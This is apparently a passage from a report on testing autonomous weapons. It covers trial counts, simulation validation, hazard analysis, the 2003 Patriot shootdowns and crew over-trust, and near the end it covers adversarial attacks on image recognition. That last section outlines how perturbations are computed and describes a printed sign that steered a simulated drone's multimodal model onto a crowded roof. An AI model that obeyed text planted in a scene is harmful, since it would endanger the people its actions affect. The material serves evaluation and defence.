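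If all 59 releases had succeeded, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 5 per cent. With 9 failures in 54 scored releases, the observed rate is 17 per cent and the upper bound is about 27 per cent. The failures were malfunctions in flight, including a faulty gyroscope and two cryptographic software problems, so this rate does not measure attacks on the wrong target. The releases do show how few trials even a large programme can run. Making 2,995 releases at the same pace would take about 50 years and more than twice the 1,260 bombs that the Air Force and Navy ordered in December 2018.

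Small samples also make each scoring decision important. The programme's scoring board had counted 11 failures, but DOT&E reclassified two of them as "no tests" because the bombs had received faulty guidance from a ground controller's system that was not representative of real operations. For requirement 2, reclassifying a single wrong attack would reduce the number of trials needed by more than 1,700, so the plan should state the scoring rules in advance.

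Other programmes fire even fewer weapons. In fiscal year 2024 the same bomb had only two successful operational tests on the F/A-18E/F and none on the F-35B or F-35C, and DOT&E listed the availability of test ranges among the causes of delay. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that the AARGM-ER, a new American anti-radar missile, succeeded in one of its three tests in fiscal year 2025. According to Defense Daily, DOT&E has warned that the reliability of the SM-3 Block IIA, a missile interceptor, is not known with high certainty, partly because there have been few live firings.

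Testers can gather more data by carrying a weapon's sensor under an aircraft without releasing the weapon. The bomb programme made over 2,260 runs at targets this way, in varied terrain and weather, which is close to the number needed for requirement 2. But such flights test only part of the weapon. The sensor logged 483 hours in these flights without a failure, whereas three of the 54 scored releases failed because of problems with the algorithms or the sensor. Another three failed after the bomb ejected its sensor cover, a step that such a flight can easily leave out.

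### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if the trials are independent, conditions occur as often in the trials as they will in use, and the weapon stays the same.

Independence depends partly on what testers count as a trial. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 72,000 pictures in a 40-minute search, but neighbouring pictures are almost identical. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision by a self-driving car's safety monitor as one trial, however many sensor readings go into it. They still call the assumption of independence "only approximate, at best", because one decision may be linked to the next.

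Flights on the same day also share the same light, dust and hills. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are. If testers fly 3,000 searches over 30 days, 100 a day, and *ρ* is 0.05, their trials are equivalent to about 500 independent searches. A record with no wrong attacks would then support an upper bound of 6 wrong attacks in 1,000 searches, rather than 1 in 1,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for correlation between results by treating the chance of failure straight after another failure as a separate unknown.

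Errors are likely to be more strongly linked in war, because every munition carries the same software. If a crew sends 20 munitions in one morning into a valley where farmers use an unfamiliar kind of tractor, all 20 may mistakenly attack tractors, even if the long-run average is 1 wrong attack in 1,000.

The conditions will change too, because an enemy will look for those in which the weapon performs worst. A weapon's own users may also change how they use it. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. Crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles, and trials against buildings are poor evidence of how well it does that.

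The assumption that the weapon stays unchanged usually fails even before a war. After the trials of the Small Diameter Bomb II, engineers put fixes for most of the failures into the next software version. The fixes probably improved the bomb, but the 54 scored releases tested the old version. Retraining a recognition model also means that earlier trials tested an old version.

Testers also need to record each failure in enough detail to show its type. Salako and Muhammad construct an example in which a car's safety monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions: two false alarms and two missed dangers. They find that counting errors without recording their type can lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions, even when assessors try to use the counts cautiously. The munition's log must therefore distinguish a missed target from an attack on a bus. When a safety officer aborts a dive, testers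 also have to work out from the recordings whether the munition would have broken off by itself.

### Learning more from fewer trials

The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action can easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. Its regulations therefore require programmes to use statistical methods to plan and analyse tests. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also supports using designed experiments to get the most information from limited resources.

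In a designed experiment, testers vary several conditions at once in a balanced pattern. Suppose five conditions might affect the distance at which the munition recognises its target, and each has two settings, such as high or low sun, giving 32 combinations. Testers can choose 16 flights so that each setting appears in eight of them and is evenly mixed with the settings of the other conditions. Every flight then helps to measure all five effects. If testers changed one condition at a time, they would need 48 flights to compare eight flights with eight for each condition. The experiment might show that low sun shortens the recognition distance by 400 metres, but testers cannot learn much from 16 flights about an error that occurs once in 1,000 searches.

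Combinatorial testing can handle more conditions. With ten conditions at three settings each, fewer than 20 well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings. But a pair that causes no trouble in its one trial may still be unsafe. If a pair causes a wrong attack one time in ten, a single trial will miss the fault 90 per cent of the time.

Evidence from earlier tests or similar weapons can reduce the number of new trials. In conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Salako and Muhammad extend, assessors state only what the earlier evidence supports and assume the worst about everything else. For instance, they may be 80 per cent confident that the munition's rate of wrong attacks is no more than 1 in 10,000. The most cautious assumption places that 80 per cent at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the remaining 20 per cent just above 1 in 1,000. After *n* clean searches, their confidence that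 the munition meets requirement 2 is:

0.8 × 0.9999^*n* / (0.8 × 0.9999^*n* + 0.2 × 0.999^*n*)

If the assessors start with 80 per cent confidence, they reach 95 per cent after 1,731 clean searches, compared with 2,995 under the standard formula. If they start with only 50 per cent, they need about 3,270, so weak earlier evidence doesn't reduce the number of searches in this case. They also have to justify the 80 per cent, and good results from an older munition with a different camera might not be enough.

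Importance sampling means running dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then correcting the estimated error rate for the difference. Suppose a lorry carrying a ladder appears in low sun in 1 search in 100, and the munition attacks it in 5 per cent of those searches. In 2,000 searches under natural conditions, testers would expect one wrong attack. If they put the lorry and the low sun into half of 2,000 simulated searches, they would expect 50. The condition is 50 times as common in the simulation as in real use, so each wrong attack counts as one-fiftieth, or 0.02, of an attack. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.02 / 2,000, or 1 in 2,000 searches.

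That estimate depends on knowing how common the lorry is. If it appears in 5 searches in 100, the rate is 1 in 400 and the munition fails requirement 2. Even if none of the other 1,000 searches led to a wrong attack, the rate in ordinary searches could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, so the testers could not yet claim that the munition meets the requirement. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need a validated simulation, detailed data or fully stated prior beliefs.

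Testers can also automate the search for failures with a program that uses each simulated result to choose the next conditions. Some tools look for places where a small change in conditions causes a sharp change in behaviour. The Department of Defense lists one such tool, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, built for testing unmanned vehicles. Engineers can use the results to fix faults, and planners can use them to choose conditions for live flights.

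A program that looks for failures keeps returning to conditions in which the munition fails, so if 400 of its 10,000 simulated searches end in a wrong attack, that does not mean 4 per cent would in use. It is also hard to interpret a result of no failures, because the program may have missed them. Testers could plant ten known faults in a copy of the munition's software and see how many the program detects. If it detects only three, finding no failures in the real software is weak evidence that there are none.

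### Checking a simulation against real flights

DOT&E's 2026 report calls live operational testing of all combat scenarios "simply not feasible", so simulation has to provide much of the evidence. Simulation can also be slow, because some decision software runs properly only in real time, as the Department of Defense warns. At that speed, 3,000 searches of 40 minutes each take 2,000 hours, or 83 days of continuous running on one simulator.

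The department's Instruction 5000.61 covers the verification, validation and accreditation of simulations, and its Manual 5000.102 covers the same processes for operational and live-fire testing. Validation means checking how well a simulation represents the real world for a particular use, and accreditation is an official decision to accept it for that use.

To validate a simulation, testers use it to predict the result of a flight, then fly it and compare the result with the prediction. For the munition, they might compare its path, the distance at which it first recognises the target, and the scores its software gives to other vehicles. As with the independent test set of images, they should keep some flights out of the data engineers use to adjust the simulation.

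A simulation may be approved for only some uses, as happened with the Small Diameter Bomb II. After comparing predictions with flights, DOT&E judged the main simulation adequate for the kinds of movement that the bomb had made in flight tests so far. The simulation had data on older small boats but none on modern ones, so it could not support claims about attacks on modern boats. The Air Force's test centre did not accredit another simulator, which it had used to collect cybersecurity data, because it could not get the necessary verification and validation data from the manufacturer, Raytheon, within the time and money available.

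A common error is to simulate a sensor that is less noisy than the real one. Suppose the munition's software scores each vehicle for its resemblance to the target and attacks if the score passes a threshold. In the simulation, the scores for lorries follow a bell curve, and the threshold lies 3.09 standard deviations above their average, so the munition would wrongly attack one lorry in 1,000. On a real flight, vibration, dust and heat haze leave the average unchanged but widen the spread by 30 per cent. The threshold is now only 2.38 standard deviations above the average, and the munition would attack almost 9 lorries in 1,000.

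Testers who compared only the averages would find a perfect match between simulation and reality, even though the simulation understated the rate of wrong attacks by a factor of nearly nine. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to compare the variability of the results as well. The department uses the term "reality gap" for problems that arise when a simulation leaves out real-world uncertainties and interactions.

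A few dozen flights cannot directly confirm a simulated rate of 1 in 1,000. Fifty flights have a 95 per cent chance of passing without a wrong attack if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and still a 60 per cent chance if it is ten times higher. Testers therefore have to check quantities that every flight produces, such as scores and position errors, and rely on the simulation to link them to rare mistakes. That link is the least certain part of the argument, especially when an enemy is involved. Civilian industry has well-developed methods for testing autonomous systems in simulation, but Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) say in *Software-Defined Defence* that these still need validation under adversarial conditions.

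### The limit on very low failure rates

Requirement 2 is lenient compared with the requirements for some safety-critical software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, is about systems that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

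They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In one set of experimental data, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98 per cent to below 0.1 per cent as programmers removed a handful of bugs. Even if that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

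The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that showing independence at such low rates takes as much testing as showing the reliability of the whole system.

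Their argument doesn't rule out testing for requirement 2, because one wrong attack in 1,000 searches of 40 minutes is about 1.5 per 1,000 hours, which they class as low reliability. The argument matters more when the acceptable rate is lower. A force that plans 10,000 searches in a war and wants to expect no more than one wrong attack needs a rate of 1 in 10,000, and so about 30,000 clean trials. For the arming circuit of a very large warhead, the acceptable rate might be far lower.

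Other specialists have mostly accepted that testing has such a limit. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific evidence can justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

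Butler and Finelli note an exception. Testers may be able to run enough trials if a system makes decisions rarely and each decision can be tested quickly. A munition decides whether to attack far less often than a flight computer adjusts an aircraft's controls, so a fast simulator could work through many years' worth of attack decisions. The result would depend on how realistic the simulator is.

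Another reply, from Bayesian researchers, is to combine a record of failure-free operation with evidence from earlier systems, or with reasons to think that a piece of software contains no faults. This is most convincing for small, simple parts such as the munition's clock, whose logic engineers can examine completely. It helps less with a recognition model, because nobody can establish by inspection that the model will never mistake a lorry for its target.

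Salako and Muhammad also describe work by Bishop and colleagues on self-driving cars, in which operators begin with limited use and expand it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. Cars gather this evidence every day, but a munition may spend years in storage and then fly thousands of searches in the first weeks of a war, leaving commanders little time to learn from the early ones.

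## Unintended engagements without an enemy's help

An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong thing even when nobody is trying to deceive it. The invented munition's recognition model might mistake a lorry with a raised crane for an air-defence vehicle with a radar mast. It might also misidentify objects absent from its training images, such as a yard full of combine harvesters. A software fault might attach a correct label to the wrong location, or another system might pass on an out-of-date report of where friendly troops are. The crew might also let a wrong attack continue because they misread the screen or trust the munition more than what they can see themselves.

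### Why a good classifier can be wrong half the time

Suppose the recognition model flags 95 per cent of targets, wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects, and is used in an area where 1 object in 100 is a target. Of 10,000 objects, 100 are targets, and the model flags 95 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 other objects. Only 95 of its 194 alerts, or about 49 per cent, are correct.

If *b* is the share of objects that are targets, the share of correct alerts is:

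0.95*b* / (0.95*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*))

| Share of objects that are targets | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| None | 0% |

The model is equally good in every row, and only the mix of objects changes.

The last row matters because the target vehicle may have driven away before the munition arrives. If the box still contains 200 other vehicles and the model's errors are independent, the munition will produce two false alerts on average, with an 87 per cent chance of at least one. Trials that always include a target can make the munition look safer than it is, because it may find and attack the target early, ending the search before it has encountered most of the other vehicles. Test plans therefore need plenty of searches with no target in the box.

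A pass mark such as "95 per cent accurate" is almost no guide to how often a weapon will attack the wrong object. If 1 object in 100 is a target, 99 per cent of alerts will be correct only if the model flags no more than about 1 in 10,000 other objects, a hundredth of a 1 per cent false-alert rate. Requirement 2 is stricter still, allowing one wrong attack in 1,000 searches. With 200 other vehicles in the box, the munition may therefore attack only about 1 in 200,000 of those it passes. Further checks would have to remove nearly all of the model's false alerts, and the pass mark should specify the traffic it assumes.

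An average also hides which objects the weapon gets wrong. The same 99 false alerts might break down as follows, again with invented figures:

| Type of object | Number met | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 6,000 | 6 | 0.1% |
| Lorries | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
| Tractors | 700 | 21 | 3% |
| Buses | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| Friendly armoured vehicles | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 9,900 | 99 | 1% |

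This model would flag three out of five friendly armoured vehicles, yet its overall error rate is 1 per cent. Adding another 10,000 cars to the test set would roughly halve the overall rate without making anyone safer. Testers should therefore report civilian vehicles and friendly forces separately, and divide civilian vehicles by type. Each group needs enough trials, because even if the munition flags none of 20 friendly vehicles, its true error rate for them could still be as high as 14 per cent.

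### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies the objects its radar detects and shows them to the crew as symbols. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there is far more traffic and the computer is more likely to confuse one object with another. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the 2003 accidents.

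During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and US Patriot units shot down two of those aircraft, killing three airmen.

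That is only one aircraft lost for every 20,500 sorties. But US units made just 11 engagements, and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates that 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board notes that with 60 Patriot units in the field, there could have been millions of occasions on which a unit observed a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to cause a death.

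#### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar signals, coming straight at them. The computer identified such missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio question that a friendly transponder answers automatically.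 When no reply came, the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so it did not answer the encrypted identification query, Mode 4. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry believed this might have made it harder to obtain the codes. The missing equipment also left the battery's crew without the wider picture of air traffic, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

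According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus their training on recognising false alarms. Hawley puts the time available at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but the difference matters when recreating the decision in a trial, because a minute is long enough to make a radio call and 10 seconds leaves time for very little.

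US Central Command concluded that the crew had not been negligent and that the transponder failure had caused the misidentification, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but it named eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the route the aircraft had to fly. The British view is more useful to testers because some transponders will always fail, and repairing this one would not have protected other aircraft.

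The inquiry recommended more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The senior officer who reviewed its findings added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work for every type of IFF failure.

#### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before each launch. Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley describes how this precaution contributed to the second shootdown.

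On 2 April the system falsely detected a ballistic missile, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a possible shot. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire by itself. When the missile switched on its own seeker, it found no ballistic missile and homed on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

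The official summary, released in December 2004, gave little detail. It said two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

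The official summary and Hawley's account of a false track also suggest different tests. If the computer misclassified a real aircraft, trials need more friendly aircraft in the sky, but if interference produced a false track, they need several radars working close together. The full inquiry reports are classified, so a careful planner would run both kinds of trial.

#### What earlier tests had shown

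Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's automatic logic misclassified objects. Hawley's 2007 review found that developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and that crews' training and procedures did not warn of it. The programme assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. When tests did reveal human errors, officials usually put them off as training problems and mostly never dealt with them. The Defense Science Board found a similar history with Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

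The board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, improving information sharing between air-defence systems, and giving operators more control over engagements. It also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises. Hawley's team recommended that the Army rethink the division of work between crew and computer, and develop more expert crews.

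The Army then tested new Patriot software together with a new battalion fire coordination centre, meant to give crews a better picture of the air traffic. Hawley reports that attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in this test. The request to release the software mostly ignored the human errors. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred when tests departed from the script. Hawley had a position to defend, since he had warned the Army about its use of the automatic mode since 1992, but the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusions about automation and training.

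If a test plan relies on people to catch a machine's errors, it should therefore make catching them a requirement with its own trials. Requirement 6 for the invented munition does this by requiring crews to abort wrong attacks within 5 seconds. Without such trials, the munition's safety record might depend on a crew action that nobody had measured.

### Hazard analysis

The Department of Defense observes in its guidebook on autonomous systems that when no operator is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Hazard analysis helps them find dangerous combinations before these occur in a trial or in war.

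A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. For the munition to attack a bus, the model must flag the bus as a target, a second look must repeat the error, and the crew must fail to abort. Analysts join these events with an "and" gate because all three have to happen. If the chances are 1 per cent, 5 per cent and 10 per cent, and the events are independent, the munition will attack 1 in every 20,000 buses it meets. If the radio link is down, the crew cannot abort and the figure rises to 1 in 2,000.

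The events may not be independent. Low sun may confuse both looks, so that the second confirms the error 80 per cent of the time. The munition would then attack 1 bus in 1,250 with a working link and 1 in 125 without it. In the Tornado case, the missing communications equipment cut the crew off from the wider air picture and may also have kept them from receiving the Mode 1 codes. A fault tree that treated the air picture and the codes as independent safeguards would have made the battery look much safer than it was.

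Fault trees are less good at finding accidents in which every part works. The launcher that fired at the F/A-18 did what its designers intended. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts examine how each command could be wrong, late or missing. This can reveal such accidents because these unsafe control actions may occur even when every part works correctly. In semi-automatic mode, the order to bring launchers to ready only prepares for a shot, but in automatic mode it allows the system to fire. An analyst who checked what the order did in each mode would have had a good chance of spotting the danger, though this is easier to say afterwards.

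Testers can use STPA's results to identify which situations to recreate. For the munition, one might be a crew extending the search box while the munition is diving, without realising that this cancels their earlier abort. STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether the munition meets requirement 2.

The Department of Defense also requires developers of autonomous weapons to follow Military Standard 882E, which ranks hazards by severity and probability. The most severe of its four categories, "catastrophic", includes any accident that could kill someone. Probability runs from "improbable" to "frequent", and an appendix gives example figures for each level. By those figures, a munition that made a fatal wrong attack in exactly 1 search in 1,000 would be rated "occasional" for probability and a high risk overall. Any lower rate, down to 1 in a million, is "remote" and a serious risk,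 which is one level lower. A munition that barely beats requirement 2 would therefore get the same rating as one hundreds of times safer, so officials need to see the measured rate as well as the rating.

The standard treats software differently because its failure rate is hard to establish. It grades software by the harm it could cause and by how much control it has. If software could cause a death and nobody could intervene, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. This approach suits the munition's clock better than its recognition model, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values set during training.

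### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a failure and watch how the whole system responds. On a test bench, they might freeze the munition's camera picture, delay its position data by half a second, or feed it an old map of friendly positions. The test plan sets a required response to each fault, such as breaking off the attack and warning the crew.

Cutting power to the Tornado's transponder on the ground could have shown whether a warning came on in the cockpit. The routine preflight check could not show this because it confirmed only that a working transponder replied. Feeding a false missile track to a Patriot battalion with its launchers on standby could have shown how crews would use the new procedure.

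Tests should also combine faults. The Tornado's transponder failed near a battery that had no Mode 1 codes loaded, and the British inquiry concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more likely. If engineers list 12 possible faults in the munition, there are 66 pairs and 220 sets of three. A bench can run all 298 cases, including the single faults, in a few nights, but it covers only the faults on the list. Even a known fault can get too little attention, as happened with the Patriot at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1991. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts that the system's timing became less precise the longer it ran, and that it failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The Patriot's failure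 was not an unintended engagement, but the same kind of error could make the munition aim at the wrong place.

Faults also commonly arise between systems from different companies. In August 2025 Reuters reported two accidents in US Navy trials of autonomous boats. In one, off California, a boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, a second autonomous boat, built by a different company, struck its side, vaulted over its deck and landed in the water. In the other, a few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain was thrown into the water.

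A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human errors, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Neither boat attacked anything, and one unnamed source is weak evidence about the causes. Still, the accidents suggest faults that testers could introduce in any trial. They could stop one vehicle without warning in the path of another, or cut the connection between the autonomy software and the engine controls to see whether the engine stops, continues or speeds up.

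### Civilians and friendly forces in the scene

Trials need realistic numbers of things the weapon should not attack. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were about 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile in 2003, and no trial could have reproduced those conditions. Simulators can come closer, and testers use them to present a Patriot battalion with many missiles and friendly aircraft at once.

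Testers could also carry the invented munition's sensor under an aircraft, as in the trials of the Small Diameter Bomb II, and run its searches over public roads with no warhead on board. The flight computer would record each moment at which the munition would have attacked. A few weeks of such flights would cover market days, harvest traffic and school buses, which planners might not think to include in range tests. The flights would leave out the dive, when the sensor gets its closest view of the target and the munition might abort the attack. Testers would have to recreate the dive on the range, with empty buses and remotely controlled lorries.

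Trials should include friendly forces with the faults they will have in war. If every friendly vehicle carries a working radio beacon, the trial tests the beacon more than the munition. Testers could switch off the beacons on a tenth of the vehicles without telling the crew, and mark another tenth on the map at positions they left an hour earlier. They should then report wrong attacks separately for vehicles with working beacons, vehicles with beacons switched off and vehicles with wrong map positions. The last two figures apply when another safeguard has already failed.

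### Testing crews and displays

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, like an attacking fighter. Ding traces part of the problem to the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Operators had to calculate this themselves during combat by comparing readings taken at different times.

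Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. His managers replied that display space was limited and that more information might overload operators. Investigators put more weight on stress and on the crew's expectation of an attack. Both explanations may be right, since an expectation is harder to correct when people have to do mental arithmetic to see the evidence against it.

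Tests of Aegis had done little to settle such questions. In a report published three weeks after the shootdown but based on earlier interviews, government auditors found that crews in the tests could work out roughly when a threat would come, from which direction and of what type, sometimes from aircraft leaving the test area. Crews will perform better when they know an attack is about to begin than when they have to decide whether there is one.

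The Department of Defense now requires the displays of autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions the operators must take and which the system will take. The displays must also give clear feedback on the system's status. A tester can check this by freezing the screen at random moments and asking the crew what the weapon will do next. With a Patriot battalion set up as it was on 2 April 2003, the tester would ask what will happen if a launcher returns to ready. If the crew answers wrongly, the display or the training has failed, even if nobody fires.

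Trials also have to recreate boredom. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study of the Patriot shootdowns, described the operator's job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. If testers show the munition's crew an attack on the wrong target every few minutes, the crew will stay alert and abort most of them. A realistic trial might include five uneventful searches and then a sixth in which the munition dives on a bus after 33 minutes.

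Such trials take a lot of time. Testers would need 59 successes in a row to support the abort rate in requirement 6 with 95 per cent confidence. Each crew should face only one or two wrong attacks, so that the trials stay independent and the attacks still surprise the crew. The programme therefore needs dozens of crews.

These crews should have no more training than those who will use the weapon, because a hand-picked crew of experts would make the munition look safer than it will be with ordinary soldiers. In the later Patriot test, by contrast, soldiers completed their training events without reaching the required standard of performance, and Hawley warns that this undermines the results. He also criticises testers for relying on questionnaires, since operators of a new system may not recognise the gaps in their own knowledge.

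Testers can measure over-trust by showing the same recorded searches to two groups of crews. One group sees only the camera picture, while the other also sees the munition's label, which is wrong in some of the searches. If 90 per cent of the first group recognise the bus but only 60 per cent of those who see it labelled "target" do, the label has caused nearly a third of crews to make an error they would otherwise have avoided.

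In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the results do not predict how often a trained crew would make the same mistake. But they raise the possibility that a short training course could turn distrust into over-trust. Testers can check this by assessing crews before the course, after it and again after longer practice.

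Even a crew that recognises a mistake may be slow to stop it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. A munition's dive lasts seconds, which leaves no time for such a delay. Hawley concludes from his years with Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. If crews fail requirement 6, testers should therefore recalculate the rate of wrong attacks as if nobody could abort them.

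## Decoys, camouflage and attacks on image recognition

The Patriot shootdowns came from faults that happened to coincide, but an enemy can look for a combination of conditions that defeats a weapon and create it repeatedly. The average failure rate in ordinary trials can then be far lower than the rate against that enemy.

Suppose the invented munition always misses its target in 3 per cent of conditions and never misses it in the rest, so its average failure rate is 3 per cent. If the enemy learns to create just one of the bad conditions, perhaps by putting a particular net over the radar mast, the failure rate rises to nearly 100 per cent, with exceptions only when the net slips or the crew forgets to put it up.

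If each condition occurs with probability *p* and the munition fails in it with probability *f*, the average failure rate is the sum of *p* × *f* over all conditions. Against an enemy, the relevant figure is the largest *f* among the conditions the enemy can create, regardless of how often those conditions occur naturally.

A long record without failures therefore gives little protection against an enemy. A condition might occur naturally in only 1 search in 10,000 but always make the munition attack the wrong thing. There is a 74 per cent chance that 2,995 trial searches would never include it. The munition would then pass requirement 2, and rightly, because its natural error rate would be a tenth of the limit. But an enemy who discovered the condition could cause a wrong attack in almost every search.

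### Ways to deceive a camera

A decoy imitates the target, and may be an inflatable or plywood copy with a heater inside to deceive an infrared camera or metal reflectors to deceive a radar. Concealment hides the real vehicle under nets, branches or smoke, or in a barn. An enemy can also leave a vehicle in plain view but use it in an unusual way. For example, if an air-defence vehicle folds its mast and joins a line of lorries, a model trained on pictures of vehicles in open fields may not recognise it.

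An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it. Attackers usually find one by calculation. If they have a copy of the model, they can work out which small change to each pixel would most raise the score of a wrong answer, make those changes and repeat. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 2019) cites a well-known case in which visual alterations to a stop sign made a model read it as a 45 mph speed limit, although a person could still read the sign easily.

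A digital attack alters the picture after the camera has taken it, which requires access to data inside the weapon. A physical attack alters the scene, for example with a printed pattern on a vehicle's roof. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) points out that a physical pattern has to survive printing, lighting and the camera's loss of detail before it reaches the model. A printer cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, a vehicle has limited flat surface, and a camera high above it cannot see fine texture.

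Newer models that process both pictures and text can be misled by written words. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes experiments by Burbano and colleagues in which a simulated drone had to make an emergency landing on either an empty roof or a crowded one. A sign on the crowded roof made the drone choose it 68 per cent of the time. The invented munition has no language model, so the words on such a sign would not mislead it, but a weapon that used a language model to interpret a scene would need this test too.

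### Missing the target and striking something else

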